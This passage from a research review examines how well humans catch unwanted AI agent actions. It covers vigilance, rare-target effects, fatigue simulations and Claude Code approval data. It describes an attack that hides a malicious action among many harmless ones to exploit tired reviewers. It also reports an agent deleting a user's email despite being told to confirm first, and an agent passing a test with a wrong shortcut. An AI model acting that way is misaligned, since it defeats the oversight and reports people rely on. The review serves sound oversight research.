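The experiments on agents are short. HAT-Lab's sessions took about 40 minutes, Yan's took 11, and the longest workflows Hossain and colleagues showed participants had 12 steps. Agents often work for much longer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 trajectories, which averaged 28 steps on one set of software tasks and 33 on a set of command-line tasks, with some reaching 200. Long unattended runs may not yet be typical, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

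No published experiment seems to have measured how many more errors people miss when an agent's trace is longer, its errors are rarer or the deadline is tighter. Psychologists have studied similar problems since the 1940s, mainly with radar-like displays and X-ray images. How far their results apply to agents depends on how closely checking a trace resembles watching a screen for blips or searching luggage X-rays for weapons.

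### Longer workflows

The closest thing to a test of trajectory length is a breakdown of the experiment with four approval screens. In 12-step workflows, people approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the time-ordered log and 13 of 60 with the ledger, which arranges the same facts by consequence. Hossain and colleagues note that the history is hardest to reconstruct from a log in these workflows, which would explain the difference. But a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points in the ledger's favor to 4 points against it.

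The same numbers give no evidence that longer workflows made people miss more. Subtracting the 12-step counts from the totals gives the results for the shorter workflows. With the log, there were unsafe approvals in 19 of 60 cases, almost the same as in the 12-step workflows. With the ledger, there were 16 of 60. Twelve steps may be few enough to read, so this result is weak evidence about a run of 200 steps.

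Automated reviewers get worse as trajectories grow. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods for finding the critical error in a run were right 35–50% of the time on short trajectories and less than 15% on long ones. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), language models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of trajectories, while their accuracy at judging individual steps was only 4 to 13 points lower. Part of the drop in finding errors comes from having more steps to choose from, since a random guess has a 1-in-10 chance of being right among 10 steps and a 1-in-100 chance among 100.

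People may also find it harder to trace an error to its source than to see that something is wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, eight people first reviewed five tasks each that real agents had carried out, and in 5 of the 40 trials they failed to identify an error. Two of these trials were hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as an error. In the other three, which used the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

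### The vigilance decrement

Fatigue is a separate problem from length, because it can affect short, easy decisions if there are enough of them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In the test he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, regular steps, and had to respond whenever it moved twice the usual distance. According to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, their attention declined after 30 minutes. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

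Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or eliminate the decline, and so could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, also describes an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. So an instruction to "review carefully" will probably do little for someone who has been approving an agent's actions for an hour. Rotating the reviewers, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends, seems more promising.

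Researchers still disagree about what declines. Some experiments found that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity, d′), but many others found only that people became more reluctant to report a signal (a higher criterion, c). For a long time, the leading explanation was that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and the criterion shifts when they come slowly, but recent work has challenged the evidence for falling sensitivity.

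People may also stop looking for part of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the other two possibilities. Suppose an observer flags 90% of signals and 5% of non-signals, giving a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.2. If the observer looks away 30% of the time and flags nothing then, the rates fall to 63% and 3.5%, d′ falls to 2.1, and c rises to 0.7. The observer appears both less perceptive and more reluctant to flag, even though their judgment while looking hasn't changed. This may be the most important of the three possibilities when people oversee agents, since some phone users stopped reading permission lists in much the same way.

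The clock test is more like a live view of an agent than like a log. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that vanish, whereas a screening image stays until the expert moves on. A wrong click in a live view can also vanish before the user understands it. A confirmation prompt waits for an answer and a log stays on the screen, so tired users can reread them if they make the effort.

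It is also unclear whether varied, active work produces the same decline. Montañez and colleagues note that many vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, and they leave open whether the findings apply to busy offices. The existing job closest to reviewing an agent may be that of the network security analysts in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, who work through long lists of alerts, most of them false. Their work is tedious too, but unlike watching a pointer, it requires them to investigate each alert.

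### The prevalence effect

Rare targets are easy to miss even when people are fresh. In a visual search task by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, this is partly because people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when targets are rare.

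Experts show the same prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards. Targets don't have to be extremely rare for people to miss many of them. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling images missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one.

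The main cause seems to be a shift in the criterion. When targets are rare, sensitivity changes little, but people demand more evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), who gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this shift as a consistent finding of earlier research.

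A shift like this could undo much of the benefit of a better approval screen, because most of the ledger's advantage over the short prompt came from people being more willing to refuse.

Feedback complicates the prediction for agents. In several recent search experiments, the criterion shifted only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without feedback, the shift often disappeared. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people began to count more cases as targets when real ones became rare.

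Users of agents get lopsided feedback. They usually see the actions they approve go smoothly, which confirms their decisions, but if they miss a subtle error, they may never find out. The search experiments suggest that a steady run of confirmed approvals makes people more willing to approve.

The images in these experiments stay on the screen until the viewer moves on, as an agent's trace does, so the effect of rarity probably applies to reviewing traces more than the vigilance decrement does. The agent studies can't confirm this because unwanted actions were common in most of them.

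The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. The equivalent for agents would be to plant harmless errors among the real requests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

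A second reviewer helps less when errors are rare, because both people tend to miss them. In the labeling experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the targets, combining several people's judgments raised the miss rate. This happens because a majority vote misses an error whenever most of the reviewers miss it. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently, their majority vote misses about 57%. For agents, it would be safer to stop an action when any one reviewer objects, though this would cause more false alarms.

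### Time pressure

The evidence on deadlines is mostly self-reported. Software practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they sometimes skipped reviews when short of time, and that they had become less careful and clicked through familiar prompts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set the same five-minute limit for everyone, so its effect is unknown.

Search experiments are also inconclusive. Caruso and colleagues expected tighter time limits to make people less willing to report a target, partly because an earlier experiment had reduced the prevalence effect by delaying people's responses. But forcing people to slow down was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments.

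Even if a deadline doesn't affect people's judgment, it can lead them to approve bad requests because they run out of time to look. Suppose a user has ten minutes for 60 approval requests and approves whatever is left at the end. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, the user could read 18 requests with the ledger or 36 with the short prompt. If the bad requests are spread evenly and the user refuses those they read at the rates in the study, they would stop about 23% of all bad requests with the ledger and 27% with the short prompt. With unlimited time, the figures would be 76% and 45%. The ledger's advantage therefore depends on having time to read it, or on showing it for only a few important requests.

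### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deploying software or deleting files. A language model scored each action's risk, and the system sent actions above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

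$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before tiring ($C$) | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
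|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks at an intermediate number of reviewed actions, because a reviewer who checks too few misses dangerous ones, while checking too many causes fatigue. Turan says that this peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The language model's risk scores are real measurements, but nobody has measured the fatigue curve.

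Real reviewers also make mistakes from the start. People using the ledger approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a session of 12 decisions. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, people rejected risky apps less often as the three weeks went on, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, far below any of Turan's capacities. A model based only on the number of reviews in one session would not predict that kind of decline.

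In an invented example of how the number of prompts matters, an agent takes 100 actions, five of them bad. One design asks the reviewer about every action. The other asks only about 30 actions selected by a screening program, including four of the bad ones. The bad actions are spread evenly among the prompts, and the reviewer follows Turan's formula with $C = 25$.

With 100 prompts, the reviewer's average chance of catching a bad action is 55.6%, so the expected number stopped is 5 × 0.556, or about 2.8. With 30 prompts, the average is 99%, so the expected number is 4 × 0.99, or about 4.0. The second design stops more bad actions even though one of the five never reaches the reviewer. The table shows how this result depends on the assumptions.

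| | Bad actions stopped with 30 prompts | Bad actions stopped with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Reviewer tires a quarter as fast | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Screening selects only two of the five bad actions | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Full recovery after a break every 25 prompts | 4.0 | 5.0 |

So fewer prompts are safer only if people tire quickly and the screening works well. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 21,840 simulated trials, in which the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Small differences between systems can also greatly change the reviewer's workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. For the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

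An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% of them resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Real users can also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users faced hundreds of prompts per session. Users who switch to automatic approval catch nothing at this stage, which is worse than the 20% floor in Turan's formula.

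### Disagreement about what is risky

Turan also measured how well reviewers agreed on which of the 125 actions were safe, needed approval or should be blocked. The result was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement, so 0.52 is moderate. The three reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following person. The pragmatic one rated 87 actions as safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement came from the roles, which called for different attitudes to risk, so the figure can't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

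If people disagree to a similar extent, some approvals of borderline actions, such as installing a software package, will reflect differences of opinion rather than failures to notice a problem.

### When to ask for confirmation

*When Should Users Check?* treats the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. Checking every step is slow, but someone who checks only at the end may have to search the whole run for an error and wait while the agent redoes the work. If every step has the same chance $p$ of being right, and each activity always takes the same time, then the expected time from a verified step $i$, with the next check at step $j$, is

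$$T(i,j) = t_c + p^{\,j-i}\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\big[(m-i)\,t_d + t_f + (j-m+1)\,t_r + T^*(m-1)\big]$$

The user spends $t_c$ on the check. If everything is right, the run continues from $j$, and $T^*(j)$ is the shortest expected time from there to the end. If the first error was at step $m$, the user inspects each step up to it ($t_d$ per step) and explains the correction ($t_f$). The agent then redoes the later steps ($t_r$ per step). A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

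The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people with a scripted agent that shopped, edited images or played Overcooked in 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but late errors took slightly longer to deal with. Each check took 38% less time because people only had to consider the latest steps. Of the participants, 81% preferred intermediate checks.

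This is the clearest measured evidence that dividing up a run makes checking easier. But the paper reports time, not the share of errors people caught, so it can't show whether more frequent checks improve detection. It also can't show what happens when errors are rare, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error.

The advice for better agents comes from simulation. For a 16-step task, the model schedules a check at nearly every step when the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it gets 99% right. At 99%, about 15% of runs would still contain an error, since 0.99 to the power of 16 is about 0.85. The model assumes that the user always recognizes the error. If users caught only 54% of wrong results, as in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, about 7% of all runs would end with an unnoticed error.

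The model also accounts only for time. Redoing a step doesn't undo a file leak, so the researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Rarer errors in longer runs

As agents improve, they make fewer errors per step, but people also give them longer tasks. These changes can cancel out, as shown by this invented example, which assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

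| Errors per step | Steps per run | Runs with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |

In the last row, someone who approves every step sees one bad request in a thousand. That is rarer than the targets in the search experiments, so the prevalence effect should be strong. For someone who reviews finished runs, errors are not rare, since a quarter of the runs contain one, but the reviewer has to find it among 300 steps. Improvement therefore makes both kinds of checking harder, the first because errors become rarer and the second because runs become longer.

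Users may also lose the skills they need for checking. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this argument to AI agents. The effect seems plausible, but measuring it would take months of use.

An experiment on rarity would be much easier. If 2% of requests were bad, researchers would need 10,000 decisions to include 200 bad requests. Eighty people could make 125 decisions each in about an hour, at 30 seconds per decision. Comparing the first and second half hours would give a rough measure of fatigue. With 100 bad requests in each half, the margin of error on the difference in the share caught could be as large as 14 percentage points.

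## How people check agents in everyday use

Experimenters can plant a bad action and count how many people stop it. In everyday use, nobody knows where all the bad actions are, so researchers have mostly asked people how they check, visited them at work, or counted their clicks. These methods show how people check outside experiments, but they rarely produce a detection rate.

### How developers divide the work

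Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, so the sample leans towards one company with generous budgets.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions and considered it their most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. One learned to do this after an agent made a technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

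Users rarely watched the agent run. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, which was also a warning sign in the tests of Magentic-UI. When users noticed an agent going wrong, their attempts to correct it midway often failed. One developer instead stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again.

How closely the developers read the finished code depended on what it was for. One approved every line of software that other people's systems relied on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Corrections also gave developers more to read, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others.

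To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanation of them.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because people use it where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched, but a match is useful evidence only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

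The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts fail, since developers can't report a bug they never found.

### Checking without finding the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* also began with interviews of 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. They checked less when a task mattered little or bored them, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this knowingly, but others realized only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, such as one who discovered that an article cited by the AI did not exist.

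The researchers then tested 36 people on six short Python programming tasks. An agent wrote the code, and each participant had to get it through automatic checks before handing it in. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In two of the tasks the code was correct, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail. In the other two it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed, so participants had to find it themselves.

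In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The table shows what happened in each case.

| What the participant did | Cases |
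|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did no extra checking. Most participants did something that felt like checking but couldn't have exposed the problem. This explains why, in 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that recorded whether employees ran additional tests would have counted most of these people as careful.

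People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that checking for longer would have led people to fix the defect in the other tasks.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no visible difference.

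The success rate rose from 10 of 36 in the first round of tasks to 18 of 35 in the second. By then, participants had practiced and had seen their first-round results. One said an unexpected failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyday users seldom learn so quickly and completely what they missed.

A visible failure may also make people more attentive, but the effect may wear off after a single success. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks differed, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

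### A correct number from one fly

Tests can also pass when the agent has used the wrong method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those speeds across the group.

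Instead, the agent used a single fly with plenty of data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Nobody could have caught this from the result, because the result was right. One developer in Dhanorkar and Passi's study said that only the end result mattered to them. Checking only the result might be enough for a single number, but the laboratory needs a method that also works when the chosen fly is unusual.

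During another analysis, the lead researcher used a plot to catch some errors quickly. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. Checking the plot is much faster than reading the code, but it can miss small errors. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. If the agent overlooks this when it moves data between them, every label is off by one video frame, but the plot still looks plausible.

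The team was better placed than most users to notice failures because its job was to find them, it knew what the answers should be, and it could rerun a task as often as it liked. Even so, it did not watch the agents continuously. The fieldwork produced detailed cases but no count of how many failures the team found or missed.

### The inbox that an agent emptied

People who use a personal agent at home may not know what to check. Peng and Li interviewed 16 people, not all of whom had used an agent like OpenClaw. They found that 14 had approached such agents because of urgency or social pressure, such as a fear of falling behind, more than because they had weighed the risks. One interviewee had thought about the agent's access to documents and passwords for online services, but had not considered that it might leave a program running.

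Telling an agent to ask first is not a reliable safeguard. In one incident collected by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, an AI safety researcher had told an agent to confirm with her before acting, but it deleted email from her real inbox anyway, and she could not stop it.

Her instruction worked only if the agent followed it. One developer whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed complained that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. A confirmation prompt enforced by separate software is safer, because the agent can't skip it by forgetting or misreading an instruction. A user who believes the agent will ask first also has a good reason not to watch it, so they may take longer to notice an unwanted action if it doesn't ask.

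She did notice the deletions and knew at once that they were wrong, so a study that scored only detection would count this as a success. But the prompt beforehand and the command to stop afterwards both failed. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that expertise and attention are not enough when the controls don't work.

### What Claude Code's approval figures count

Companies that make agents can count far more approvals than an interview study can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published its figures to explain why an automatic reviewer would replace most of these prompts by default.

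That sounds careless, but an approval rate can't show how many unwanted actions got through. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that concern unwanted actions, $H$ the share of those that users refuse, and $F$ the share of acceptable actions that they refuse. The overall refusal rate is then

$$bH + (1-b)F = 0.03$$

One equation can't determine three unknown quantities. In the following invented examples, users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts each time.

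| Unwanted actions | Unwanted actions refused | Acceptable actions refused | Detection rate | Unwanted actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 29 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 70 |

Users approved 97% of the prompts, so if more than 3% concerned unwanted actions, users must have approved some of those actions. Nobody has published the actual share of such prompts.

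The figure also leaves out every action for which no prompt appeared. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, only 10 of 140 rules were "allow" rules. People may become much more willing to write such rules after answering prompts for weeks.

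Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That fits the effort that developers in the interviews put into planning. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, while a command that lists the files in a folder leaves little to improve.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier figures from Anthropic, in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, and experienced users may have learned when to step in. But people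 can interrupt an agent to add a detail as well as to stop a mistake, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably the ones who trusted it from the start.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also ran an experiment that did measure a detection rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt would not run anything dangerous.

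Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the unsafe request, far below the 45% of unsafe requests that people refused with the short prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, while these testers saw one unsafe request per session and nobody had told them to look for it.

Detection was also worse in longer sessions. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest published measurement of habituation to an agent's prompts, and it is consistent with the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. People who click Allow without reading get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful to begin with.

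Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, like Claude Code's users, their d′ would be about 0.8, indicating some ability to recognize the dangerous command, and their c would be about 1.5, indicating a very strong tendency to approve.

The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). People stopped six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

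Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because users who see fewer prompts can leave its agent working for longer. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and some may have approved the command for that reason. The gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it, but an independent study should repeat the test, publish the commands and count false alarms.

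There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic had a language model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. So some unwanted actions get past people who approve actions by hand. But these percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users chose their own settings, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

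### Seven differences between laboratory and everyday use

The laboratory figures may not carry over to everyday use, because at least seven of the conditions under which people check agents are different. Some of these differences make people more likely to notice unwanted actions, and others make them less likely to.

| In everyday use | Likely effect on detection | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
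| Nobody tells the user to look for problems | Lower | Experiment on phishing |
| Bad actions are probably rarer | Lower | Experiments on images |
| The task is the user's own | Higher | Argument |
| Real money, data or work is at stake | Higher, if the user recognizes the stakes | Interviews |
| The user knows the subject and the agent better | Higher for the subject, lower for the agent | Small studies, usage data |
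| The user has other work to do | Lower | Interviews |
| Errors can come to light later | Higher in the end, but often too late | Cases and argument |

The phishing experiment is good evidence of how being told to check affects what people notice, because it changed only what participants knew about the study's purpose. Anthropic's testers and the users in HAT-Lab had no such warning, and both groups missed most of what the researchers had planted. They still knew they were being studied, which may have made them more careful than they are at home.

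Anthropic's experiment is unusual in making the bad action rare, and its detection rate was low, as the prevalence effect would predict. But no group of testers saw dangerous commands more often, so the experiment can't show how much of the result was due to rarity.

**Whose task it is.** People know things about their own tasks that they would never write down. Yan's participants had to guess whether an imaginary traveler would want a lounge pass, which a real traveler would know. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could reopen a written list of requirements at any time, and few people write one for their own tasks. Developers told Dhanorkar and Passi that they struggled to spell out what seemed obvious to them. On balance, owning the task should help people notice unwanted actions more than technical errors. No study seems to have compared the same people on their own and assigned tasks.

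In interviews, people consistently say that they check important work more carefully. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the programming tasks had felt unimportant and not worth much effort. If many participants felt this way, experiments without real consequences underestimate how well people check when something matters. But none of these studies varied the stakes and measured detection, and people's accounts of their own diligence are weak evidence. Many everyday tasks also matter less than researchers imagine, so people will check them less.

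Most people know their own work better than a laboratory task. The results by programming skill suggest that this helps them notice unwanted actions, although HAT-Lab's experts did no better than anyone else. People also check an agent less after months of use if it usually works. One interviewee for *Looks Fine to Me* examined the agent's work until it seemed to be doing well, and then thought, "Okay, I can offload this." For routine work with a reliable agent, the drop in checking seems likely to outweigh the benefit of knowing the work, because people rarely use subject knowledge on output they don't read.

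Agents are useful mainly because people can do other things while the agents run. One interviewee for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. In experiments, people usually have nothing to do but the task. Distraction seems unlikely to help people notice unwanted actions, but no agent study has compared people with and without a distraction.

**Delayed discovery.** User studies count the errors people catch during the session. In everyday use, people also find errors later, for example when a customer complains the next day or a program breaks a month later, at least if the errors have visible consequences. If an agent sends a private file to the wrong person, the file's owner may never know. People also learn less about how well they check when they discover an error late, since they may not remember what they looked at before approving the action.

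These effects can't be added together, because nobody has measured their size for agents. The first two have the best evidence, and both suggest that people detect less in everyday use than in laboratory studies. Ownership and stakes are the main reasons to expect better detection in everyday use, but the evidence for them is weaker.

### Economy or drift

If people check only some of an agent's work, they may be using their time sensibly. A check is worth making when

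$$p\,q\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that something is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the check catches it, $L$ is the loss that catching it would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose that 2% of tasks go wrong and a five-minute check catches half of the errors. The check pays off only if it prevents a loss worth more than 500 minutes of work, or over eight hours.

Dhanorkar and Passi describe the four shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, though they say some may carry risks that need reducing. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their value if users must review every action.

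A more worrying reading is that people drift into approving actions without reviewing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Besides its argument about lost skills, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if a company trained an agent on approvals that people gave without thinking, the agent could learn that people welcome actions they never read. The paper presents no new data. Passi is an author of this paper, the interview study and the fieldwork, so the three are not independent sources. The two readings are compatible, because a shortcut can be sensible when someone adopts it and become a bad habit later.

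Checking less makes sense only if people judge the risk roughly correctly, which requires knowing when a check is inadequate. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were nearly as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed one. The results of Anthropic's experiment are even harder to explain as a sensible way of saving effort. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester could reasonably believe that the agent is fairly safe and approve an ambiguous request. But a clearly dangerous command is itself evidence of danger, and the testers who saw it late were much less likely to stop it. They had probably stopped reading the prompts, unless they were a less careful group or thought nothing could go wrong in a test environment.

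People seem to be both choosing where to check and drifting into checking less. The developer who reads every line of important code but lets a prototype run unchecked is choosing, and so are people who focus on reviewing plans. The drift is most visible in permission prompts, where the same Allow button covers a file listing and a dangerous command. Agent makers could test this with data they already have, by reporting how refusal rates change with the severity of the command and the number of prompts a user has already answered. If experienced users approve nearly all harmless commands but still stop most dangerous ones, a 97% approval rate is not a concern.
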